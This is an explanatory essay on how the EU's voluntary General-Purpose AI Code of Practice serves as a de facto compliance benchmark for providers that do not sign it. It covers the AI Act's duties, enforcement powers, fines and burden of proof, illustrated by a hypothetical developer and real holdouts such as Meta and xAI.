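# What happens to non-signatories when a voluntary code becomes the compliance benchmark

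## What does it mean for a voluntary code to become a benchmark?

A voluntary code is a written set of commitments that no law obliges a firm to sign. Newspapers, banks, payment companies and online platforms have worked under such codes for years, and the European Union has had one for developers of general-purpose artificial intelligence since 2025. Some codes affect only the firms that sign them. A code becomes a compliance benchmark when a regulator or court uses it in practice to judge whether a firm has met a legal duty, and it then also affects firms that never signed it.

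Any firm within a code's intended scope that has not signed it, or has not signed the relevant part, is a non-signatory; one that turned down an invitation to sign, or signed and later withdrew, is a holdout. Both are acting lawfully, but the legal duty behind the code still binds them, and the official who decides whether they have met it has the code available. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 account by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, reports that the regulator assumed in its first formal letters that developers had by then either signed the EU code or were "complying with its three chapters another way". Non-signatories must comply with the statute but have no legal duty to follow the chapters, so Mätzler is describing a benchmark when putting their compliance in terms of the chapters.

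An imaginary developer, Norwick, sells a capable AI model in Europe. The code describes tests to run before release, but Norwick thinks poorly of them and uses its own method, a long simulation in which the model works unsupervised inside a replica of a company's network while engineers count the harmful things it does. This method may be better or worse than the code's. How much trouble Norwick faces for using it depends on the code's legal weight and on what people mean when they warn that refusing to sign brings "a higher burden".

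### Why lawmakers leave the detail to a code

If a statute listed the required tests in a field like AI, the list might be out of date before the first inspection. Prović (2025) argues in *From Code to Compliance* that specific rules go out of date, while vague ones leave companies guessing what compliance looks like. Words such as "adequate", "reasonable" and "state of the art" address the first problem. A duty to use state-of-the-art methods becomes stricter as methods improve, without any amendment, and lets each firm look for a cheaper or better way to achieve the same result.

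The drawback is that nobody can tell from the statute alone whether Norwick's simulation is good enough. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, makes a similar criticism of "systemic risk", the concept on which the EU's AI Act bases its duties for the most capable models. Carey argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law as a flexible category rather than resolving it.

In EU product law, standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC usually supply the missing detail, but their work can take years, and a code is faster to produce. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), the AI Act sets high-level duties, such as having a policy for complying with copyright law, and a code of practice implements them. The code is likely to be the most detailed official account of what those duties might involve, so a regulator with few technical staff has good reason to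 use it. Prović, an official at the EU's AI Office, expects the EU code to show how the European Commission will interpret the Act.

One objection to using a code as a benchmark is that it may demand more than the statute does. *EU AI Act unpacked #19*, by the law firm Freshfields, found obligations in the first draft of the EU code that the Act did not contain. In April 2025 a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, made the same complaint about the third draft and argued that the Commission would overreach its powers by approving it unchanged. Both criticisms concern drafts, and the European Commission maintains that the finished code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. If the code does exceed the Act, signatories will have chosen to accept the extra demands, whereas Norwick would be judged by demands that no legislature enacted. Norwick's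 best argument in any dispute is therefore that its testing can fall short of the code and still comply with the law.

### The EU code for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under the AI Act, all GPAI providers have duties on documentation and copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

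The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or GPAI Code, fills in these duties. It is supervised by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for providers of GPAI models. The AI Office launched the drafting process in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it. They held three rounds of consultation with, by the Commission's count, over 1,400 participants and more than 1,600 written submissions. The Frankfurt law professor Alexander Peukert was one of the drafters, and Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* describes the code as a co-regulatory instrument, not formal EU law. An official who holds a non-signatory to the GPAI Code is therefore applying a text that no parliament voted on and the Commission did not write, although the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have endorsed it as adequate.

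The code has three chapters, and a provider may sign some without the others, as the developer xAI did. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of GPAI models. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting details such as a model's design, training data and energy use. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories agree to collect only lawfully accessible material from the web, respect machine-readable opt-outs and handle complaints from rights holders. The Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Prović reported in July 2025 that the chapter's drafters had five to fifteen companies in mind, though about 33 models already exceeded the computing threshold.

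That last chapter overlaps with the frontier safety frameworks that several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had before the Code existed. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, at what level it adds safeguards, and when it would hold a model back. The Code commits signatories to a more prescriptive version, called the Safety and Security Framework. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the developer must use it to fix in advance the points at which it will run evaluations; define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of its models has reached; estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far; and assign responsibility inside the company. The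 AI Office receives the framework unredacted. Norwick might well have a frontier safety framework of its own that does half of this, or does all of it in a different order, and a regulator would then have to decide how much the differences matter.

The Act called for a code by 2 May 2025, but the text came out on 10 July. The duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line.

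The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published during this first period of enforcement, shows how far the Code has moved towards being read as law. It interprets a single commitment, about who inside a company answers for systemic risk, using the methods lawyers apply to statutes: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of the provision, and general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It describes the measures as things providers are "required" to do. That is natural for signatories, who promised to do them. But an authoritative reading of the commitment, with a detailed checklist attached, is also the obvious standard for judging Norwick's arrangements.

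### How a code gains legal weight

A code can influence a court even if no statute mentions it. Suppose a customer sues Norwick for careless testing. The judge may treat the code as evidence of what careful developers do. Norwick's departure from the code is then one fact among many, and Norwick can answer it by showing that its simulation catches more problems than the code's tests would. A harsher judge might draw an adverse inference, concluding that the testing was bad merely because Norwick refused to sign the code or departed from it. That inference would largely ignore the quality of the simulation.

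Other kinds of weight depend on a written rule. Under a "comply or explain" rule, a firm may either follow the code or explain what it does instead. Freshfields used this label for the AI Act's scheme. It fits reasonably well, though the Commission assesses whether the explanation is good enough.

A presumption of conformity gives more protection to firms that follow a text, because the authority must take them to comply with the law unless someone shows the contrary. The AI Act attaches this effect to harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. The July 2026 regulation amending the Act, published on EUR-Lex, refers to them in those terms. Signatories to the GPAI Code can use its measures to demonstrate compliance, but the Act gives them no presumption of conformity, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European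 Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) correctly explains. Commentators sometimes mistakenly say otherwise, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* states that companies following the Code gain the presumption. A signatory that keeps its commitments will seldom notice the difference, but it would matter in a contested case, where the Commission remains free to find that the signatory has still fallen short.

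A safe harbour is stronger than a presumption. It protects firms that follow a code from some or all liability, and it can do so even where their conduct caused harm. The GPAI Code does not offer one. A provider can follow the Copyright chapter fully and still lose a copyright case, since the courts decide what copyright law requires. Neither a presumption nor a safe harbour makes Norwick's own method unlawful, but both make it harder to defend than the code's, because Norwick has to win an argument that its competitors can skip.

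Extending a code to everyone is different in kind because it removes the choice of whether to follow it. As adopted in 2024, Article 56 of the AI Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act never specified what this would mean for non-signatories. On the strictest reading, the code would have become the only way to show compliance, and Norwick's simulation would have been useless for that purpose however good it was. The 2026 amendment replaced that paragraph, and the new version on artificialintelligenceact.eu no longer includes the power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. It can still write binding common rules where no adequate code exists, but an adequate code remains voluntary.

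Voluntary codes can have more effect in practice than the formal routes suggest. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks* (2025), a study of the EU's law on online platforms, observes that codes which are voluntary on paper can have de facto legal consequences once they are part of a binding framework, and that it is hard to tell where cooperation ends and obligation begins.

### Four meanings of "a higher burden"

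Lawyers and companies often say that a firm that refuses to sign a code faces a higher burden. They may mean any of four things, and a firm can face one without the others.

The burden of proof decides which side loses when neither can establish a disputed fact. Suppose the Commission believes that Norwick's simulation misses a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, but the evidence is evenly balanced and no further test will settle the question. Norwick wins if the burden lies with the Commission and loses if it lies with Norwick. Only a legal rule can shift the burden, and the burden affects the outcome only in close cases.

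A burden of explanation is lighter and much more common. Norwick must show and document how its method meets the duty, but doesn't have to disprove a breach. The European Commission expects this of providers outside the GPAI Code and suggests a gap analysis, which compares the firm's own measures with the Code's. For Norwick, that could mean a long document comparing its simulation with each evaluation in the Safety and Security chapter, and weeks of work for engineers and lawyers. The document would meet the burden of explanation, but it would not settle who loses a dispute if the evidence is evenly balanced. The AI Act says outsiders must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, a requirement that falls somewhere between explanation and proof.

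Non-signatories may face more frequent checks even when the legal standard is the same for everyone. The European Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers, and more requests for access to test their models, because it knows less about how they comply. More frequent checks can put them at a disadvantage. For example, if a signatory and a non-signatory each have the same minor breach, and any one inspection has a 10% chance of finding it, five independent inspections of the non-signatory will find it with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The non-signatory is then about four times as likely to have the breach on its record as a signatory inspected once, although the two firms are equally compliant.

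A regulator can impose heavier penalties only after it has found a breach. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Norwick turns over €2 billion a year, it risks a fine of up to €60 million. Signing does not change that maximum, but it may lower the fine, because the Commission may count a signatory's commitments under the Code in its favour when it sets the amount. If a signatory pays €30 million and Norwick pays €40 million for the same breach, Norwick will feel that it has paid €10 million for refusing to sign. Legally, the €10 million is a discount Norwick did not earn, and that is probably harder to challenge than a penalty, because a firm can object to being punished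 for a lawful choice but has weaker grounds for objecting to leniency towards another firm.

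## What does the EU AI Act ask of a provider that does not sign?

The AI Act places the same duties on providers whether or not they have signed the GPAI Code. Signing changes how a provider shows that it has met them.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information and documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page exempts open-source models from both documentation duties unless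 they pose systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the current wording in its marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity. They must also evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

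Norwick, the imaginary developer that tests its model in a home-made simulation of a company network, would have trouble showing that its method is "standardised", because a method that only one firm uses may be excellent and still not meet that description. Norwick would have this problem even if no code existed. Its best answer is probably to write the protocol down so that outsiders can repeat the test.

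Some duties allow no alternative means of compliance. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, and a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

### Standards, codes and other means

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) give providers the same three ways to show compliance. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the duty. Until such a standard exists, a provider may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

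Relying on a code is weaker than having a presumption of conformity, because the Commission may remain unpersuaded without having to rebut anything. EU legislators confirmed this when they amended the Act in July 2026. In recital 41 of the amending regulation, they wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and, in particular, do not grant a presumption of conformity (Council of the EU, 2026).

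The Act does not define "alternative adequate means", but its wording helps non-signatories. The means must be adequate for complying with the obligations in the Article, so Norwick has to show that its testing satisfies Article 55, not that it is equivalent to the Code's. Officials and lawyers can easily forget this once they start comparing Norwick's testing with the Code's.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) calls the Code a temporary tool until harmonised standards are ready. A provider could therefore decline to sign, explain its own methods for a few years, and then adopt the standards to gain a presumption of conformity, which signing the Code does not provide.

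### Can the Commission still extend the Code to everyone?

The Commission can no longer give a code general validity by implementing act, a type of binding decision, because the 2026 amendment removed that power from Article 56(6). The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Recital 41 states that approving codes in this way is "not strictly necessary" because they have so little legal effect. The Commission's 2025 guidelines still describe the old power and are out of date on this point.

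The remaining adequacy assessment concerns whether the text of a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office and the AI Board used to make this assessment jointly, but the Commission now makes it, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Signatories can rely on a finding that the GPAI Code is adequate, but that finding does not show whether Norwick's methods are adequate.

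Since the amendment, nobody can approve a code by implementing act, but Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code. On a literal reading, no provider adheres to an approved code, so even signatories would have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. The legislators surely did not mean this, since they wrote in recital 41 that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has found adequate.

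Under Article 56(9), the Commission may also impose common rules on all providers if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Neither condition holds at present, because the Code came out in July 2025 and received a positive assessment. The Commission must keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives, however, and a future negative finding might allow it to impose common rules. Those rules would bind both Norwick and the signatories, so whether a provider had signed would matter much less.

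### What the Commission promises signatories and expects of others

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission acknowledges both points in its FAQ on the guidelines, but adds that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. For a provider deciding whether to sign, they are the best available evidence of how the Commission will enforce the Act.

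The Commission promises to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. It also offers them "increased trust", reasoning that they will be open about their measures. For the first year, it also promised that if a signatory had not implemented every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it catch up. That concession ended when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

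Non-signatories must both report their measures to the AI Office and explain them. The Commission gives a gap analysis only as an example of how to do this. Articles 53 and 55 do not use the term, and a provider could choose another format, perhaps one organised around the Act's own duties. The warning about additional requests for information and model access covers the model's entire life, including later modifications. Since the Commission justifies the warning by its own lack of knowledge, Norwick can weaken the case for extra requests by explaining its measures well at the start, though this does not guarantee that the AI Office will ask for less.

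Providers gain or lose the Code's benefits chapter by chapter. The European Commission states in its FAQ on signing that a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way to demonstrate compliance "in that respect". A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter but not the Copyright chapter can use the Code to answer questions about its risk assessments, but must show by other means that its copyright policy complies. A provider may sign or withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign the new version when the text changes.

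The Commission expects every provider of a model with systemic risk to report proactively, whether under the Code or as part of its alternative means of compliance. Norwick's refusal to sign therefore does not allow it to wait for a request before reporting.

### Investigations under Articles 91 to 93

The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which advises technology companies, reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", informal discussions with a provider's staff. The firm says these dialogues continue now that the AI Office's formal powers are in force, and that the office may use those powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns.

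Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal letters to both signatories and non-signatories.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. It can do this only when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, for example after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. Refusing to sign the Code is not one of these grounds. Norwick still has a practical motive to write a thorough explanation, because more complete answers are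 harder for the AI Office to call insufficient.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The clause on steps to comply does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. For safety, the Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. So officials cannot use Article 93 to order Norwick to run the Code's tests merely because they find its simulation unconvincing. The clause on restricting or recalling a model requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", as all measures must be, but a provider facing a recall would certainly argue that the Commission needs equally solid grounds for its most drastic measure.

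A provider of a model with systemic risk may also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares the procedure to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct. The procedure lets a non-signatory make specific promises about a particular risk without accepting a whole chapter of the Code.

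### How Article 101 treats a signature

The Commission may fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine: infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, mishandling a request for information, failing to comply with a measure under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. The 3% ceiling applies to all four. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for failures over information and access, but Article 101 has no such tier.

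The single ceiling on fines matters more to non-signatories than to signatories. If the AI Office sends Norwick more requests, Norwick has more chances to give an incomplete answer, and a careless answer can lead to a fine even if the model complies with Article 55.

When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must also take account of commitments in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. The Commission's guidelines describe a possible reduction for providers that have implemented their commitments, not merely signed the code. A signatory's commitments might count against it if it broke a promise to the AI Office. The Commission must take account of binding commitments under Article 93 in the same way, so a non-signatory that has made some can ask for a similar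 reduction.

### Does the Act reverse the burden of proof?

Critics can make a serious argument from the wording that the European Commission could find a non-signatory in breach without proving that it had tested its model badly. A signatory "may rely" on the Code, whereas a non-signatory "shall demonstrate" that its means are adequate. The Commission adds in its FAQ that non-signatories must present arguments for the adequacy of their means, which it will assess. If it finds Norwick's arguments weak, it might say that Norwick has broken Article 55(2) by failing to demonstrate that its means are adequate. Article 101 covers infringements of "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", and Article 55(2) is arguably one of them.

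Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds an infringement committed intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the response. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction to review the fine, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

Article 52 of the Act also supports the reply. It lets a provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the provider is "not able to demonstrate" this, the Commission must reject the argument and the model counts as one with systemic risk. Article 52 therefore places the burden on the provider and states what happens if it fails, whereas Articles 53(4) and 55(2) state no such consequence. If the drafters had wanted to treat every non-signatory that fails to persuade the Commission as an infringer, they could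 have said so, as legislators in some other fields have.

General EU law supports the same conclusion. Article 48 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the presumption of innocence, and the Court of Justice applied that principle to competition fines in *Hüls v Commission* (1999). In *Baustahlgewebe v Commission* (1998), also a cartel case, it held that the Commission must prove the infringements it finds. Fines under the AI Act resemble competition fines because the Commission imposes them, they rise with turnover, and they must be dissuasive. The fining power is only four months old, so no court has ruled on how these principles apply to Article 101, but the Court is unlikely to give AI developers much less protection than it gives cartel members.

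Critics could respond with a rule from competition law, but the analogy is poor. Under that rule, a company that admits to a restrictive agreement but claims an exemption must prove that it meets the conditions for the exemption. Norwick would bear the same burden of proof if alternative adequate means were an exemption of this kind, but it maintains that it has complied with Article 55 and is not asking to be excused from it.

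Even so, a provider that files nothing takes a risk. In *Aalborg Portland v Commission* (2004), the Court accepted that one party's evidence may require an explanation from the other, and that if none is given, the first party may have met its burden of proof. Suppose an evaluation shows that Norwick's model gives detailed help with attacks on power grids. If Norwick has filed nothing about how it tests for this, the Commission can reasonably infer that the testing was inadequate. But the Commission has to address Norwick's protocol, results and reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable if Norwick has filed them.

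Articles 53(4) and 55(2) are better read as placing a burden of explanation on the provider, which the Commission can enforce through requests for information. The Commission still has to prove any breach of the underlying duties. This reading is weakest where Norwick has explained itself fully and the evidence about its simulation is evenly balanced. On the critics' reading, Norwick loses because it has not demonstrated adequacy. Even then, the Commission would have to show negligence, which is difficult against a firm that documented its method carefully and had reasonable grounds to believe in it.

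A gap analysis can hurt the provider that writes it, because it lists every point at which the provider does less than the Code recommends. If one of those points turns out to breach the Act, the provider can hardly claim that it had not noticed the difference. Norwick's lawyers will want the analysis to give a reason for each admitted gap.

### Is the Code voluntary in name only?

Within days of the Code's publication, Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, lawyers at William Fry, questioned how voluntary it was. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, they objected to what they called a two-tier system, in which the Commission would support signatories that fell short during the first year while non-signatories faced immediate legal risk.

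The criticism overstated the immediate danger. The Commission could not fine anyone or formally demand documents until August 2026, so during that first year non-signatories were at no greater risk of fines than signatories. They did lack the Commission's assurance of good faith and had less reason to expect help, but that difference has since lapsed.

Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes the Commission's promise of a "reduced administrative burden" for signatories. It also reports the view of Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, that the Code went beyond the Act and left signatories with a heavier regulatory burden than non-signatories. If de Champris is right, a provider might sensibly save effort by refusing to sign. Both claims can be true of different firms. Signing spares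 a company whose internal procedures already resemble the Code from having to defend them, but a company with very different procedures may find it far more work to rebuild them than to defend them.

The Code is legally voluntary. The Act gives non-signatories their own route to compliance, signatories can leave whenever they like, and since July 2026 the Commission has lacked the power to give the Code general validity. The phrase "voluntary in name only" is fairer as a description of the pressure on a small developer. A firm of ninety people may sign a chapter it dislikes because it has nobody to spare for writing its own explanation and answering follow-up questions for years, work that a large company can assign to a team of lawyers.

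The size of the AI Office adds to this pressure. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU expand its staff for supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. Officials with little time will find it easier to check a provider against a familiar list than to learn an unfamiliar method, even if they have no hostility towards non-signatories.

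The Code could also be too lenient to be a reliable benchmark. Andrews reports that several members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing late changes that weakened risk assessment and removed elements of public transparency. One of them, Axel Voss, wrote that the group still felt the Code narrowed the scope of the Act. If they are right, a provider could match every measure in the Code and still breach the Act. Norwick should therefore check its methods first against the Articles and then against the Code, even though the Commission's suggested gap analysis starts from the Code.

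### A gap analysis for one measure

Suppose Norwick agrees with most of the Safety and Security chapter but objects to Measure 8.1, which covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ provides only for opting out of whole chapters, so Norwick declines the chapter. It still follows the other measures and replaces Measure 8.1 with its own arrangement.

The measure requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Roughly, these mean supervising the whole system, managing the risks day to day, helping and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking independently that the arrangements work. Norwick, which has ninety employees, thinks this is too many roles. It gives day-to-day management and monitoring to one release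 board of five engineers, any one of whom can stop a release. To compensate for combining these roles, it pays an outside firm to review the board's decisions every three months and report directly to the company's directors.

The part of Norwick's gap analysis that deals with Measure 8.1 might look like this:

| Responsibility in the Code | Norwick's arrangement | Gap | Evidence Norwick could attach |
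|---|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | The directors review systemic risk every quarter | None | Minutes of the reviews |
| Risk ownership | The release board | None | The board's written mandate |
| Risk support and monitoring | The same release board | No separate person or team | Records of releases that a single member stopped; the outside firm's comments on the board's monitoring |
| Risk assurance | The outside firm, every three months | None | The contract and the review reports |

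Besides providing the table, Norwick would have to explain how its arrangement satisfies the Act. It has a good argument, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how they should divide the work among their staff. Norwick can argue that the Code's four roles are one way to ensure that somebody notices a danger and acts on it, and that a five-way veto with frequent outside review is another. It should then offer evidence that the veto works. If the board has considered eight releases and single members have delayed two of them, the documents from those two cases would be more convincing than several pages of principle. If nobody has ever used the veto, the AI Office may fairly wonder whether engineers feel free to use it against their own colleagues.

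Norwick would also need to keep the document current. If Norwick doubled in size and its release board began approving models that the board's own members had built, the original justification would be much weaker.

A signatory, by contrast, describes its four responsibilities in the Safety and Security Framework that the chapter requires, and submits the Framework to the AI Office with a Model Report on the particular model. It does not have to argue that four roles are better than two, or that they satisfy Article 55. If the AI Office has doubts, it will ask whether the people named in the Framework exist and do the work. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists both documents among those that providers submit through its secure filing system, and has a separate entry for reports on how non-signatories "intend to comply".

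Because Norwick disagreed with one measure and stayed outside the chapter, it lost the easier way to demonstrate compliance for the entire chapter. It must account for all its safety measures, including those it copied from the Code. This does not necessarily mean writing more pages than the signatory, because a Framework and a Model Report are substantial documents and Norwick has no duty to produce them in the Code's format.

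### How the benchmark gains detail

Norwick's comparison may not stay accurate for long, even if neither the company nor the Code changes. The Commission's report on responsibility for systemic risk, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the Code much as a lawyer interprets a statute. It covers Commitment 8 and includes a checklist for one part of it, Measure 8.1, because, according to the abstract, "the need for clarification is greatest here". The report also compares the Code's measures on responsibility, resources and risk culture with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to set priorities for implementation.

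If Norwick filed its gap analysis in September, it compared itself with a short list of responsibilities. An official who opens the file in November also has the checklist, which draws on the practices of industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. If the checklist calls for the people who monitor a risk to be independent of those who manage it, Norwick's single release board would look worse than it did in September, even though neither Article 55 nor the text of Measure 8.1 would have changed.

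Signatories face a similar problem. They can refuse to sign a revised Code, but they cannot opt out of a report that reads more into the existing text. They did accept some of this in advance. In a passage of the safety chapter that Andrews quotes, they recognise the importance of "purposive interpretation", or reading the text in light of its aims, because AI develops so quickly. Norwick never agreed to that, so it can object that an expansive reading of someone else's promise gives the Commission little evidence of what Article 55 requires of Norwick.

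The report may also help Norwick. It takes account of proportionality, the principle of EU law that a burden should not exceed what its purpose requires. A firm of ninety people has an obvious argument that it needs fewer separate roles than a company of several thousand. Norwick could at least use the checklist to anticipate objections, but it would have to answer them one by one, and do so again whenever the Commission publishes a similar report on another part of the chapter.

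## Who declined the EU code, and how has the Commission treated them?

Meta is the best-known real developer in Norwick's position. The AI Office invited every provider to sign the GPAI Code, and Meta refused. xAI signed one of its three chapters, and the large Chinese developers have signed none. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to question all of them formally. As far as outsiders can tell, it has pressed hardest on OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the whole Code. This could be wrong, because the Commission has not named most of the firms it has written to.

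### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were on the first list of signatories. The European Commission's list in September 2026 had 21. The American technology companies on it are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. It also includes three well-known European developers, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI, and Cohere of Canada. The other nine are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias.

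In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories to the code. By September, AI Studio Delta had joined and eight of the original signatories were gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The list does not include reasons for the changes. Some of the eight may have withdrawn before enforcement began, which would make them holdouts, or the AI Office may have removed them after deciding that they did not develop general-purpose models. None of them is a major model developer, so their departure probably matters little for the Safety and Security chapter.

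xAI appears separately, as a signatory of that chapter alone. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek do not appear at all. Meta is clearly a holdout, since it announced its refusal. The Chinese companies are harder to classify. In the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the invitation went to providers in general, and the Chinese developers seem never to have answered it in public. They may object to the Code, or they may have decided that a European signature was not worth the trouble.

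### The reasons Meta and xAI gave

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025, one day after the invitation, that the company would not sign the Code. He said that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI, that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act.

Lawyers and a trade body had also made Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act, which the Commission rejects. Meta's complaint about uncertainty is more surprising, because the Commission advertises legal certainty as a benefit of signing. The Commission's October 2026 checklist gives that complaint some support, because it added detail to a promise signatories had made fifteen months earlier. But Meta did not gain certainty by refusing, since nobody has defined "alternative adequate means" either. A company with a large legal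 department may prefer to argue about the wording of a statute rather than that of a voluntary promise.

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were damaging to innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. Refusing the Copyright chapter does only so much about that objection, because the Act itself requires a copyright policy. The European Commission notes beside xAI's name that the company must show compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means.

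xAI's choice also bears on Meta's argument. Here was a company openly hostile to much of the EU's approach that still found the safety chapter acceptable. It may have had tactical reasons, such as wanting an easier relationship with the AI Office on the subject where enforcement would be most serious. Still, Meta would have to explain why a chapter that its competitors accepted, including one that shares its dislike of the rest, was unworkable for Meta.

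The Commission has told both companies what it tells every non-signatory, that they must comply by other means and should expect more questions. When the first list of signatories came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is some evidence against that accusation, at least for the largest companies.

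### What signatories gained

The most tangible benefit of signing has been a seat on the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs to keep the Code's application consistent. The taskforce first met on 30 January 2026. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) named OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the companies that had joined, and described the taskforce's work as coordination on guidance, technical developments and research.

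The group had met four times by mid-July. At the fourth meeting, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office discussed how information about a model's use after release could help assess systemic risk, alongside developers' pre-release tests. The meeting also covered web crawling and how rights holders can reserve their copyright.

The Act is vague on these subjects, and the AI Office will need a working view of them before it can judge any company's compliance. Suppose the participating companies persuade it that checking a random sample of conversations every month is enough to monitor a released model. Norwick, which has engineers investigate every user complaint instead, was not there to argue for its own approach. It would learn of the monthly sample when guidance appeared, and would then have to explain why it uses a different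 method. Its competitors would have had months to prepare, and some of them would have helped choose the method.

The Taskforce cannot change the Act, and the AI Office can also hear from non-signatories in private meetings and public consultations. It is unclear how much companies have influenced the AI Office through the Taskforce. But non-signatories plainly lack early warning and the chance to object before an official's tentative view becomes the usual one.

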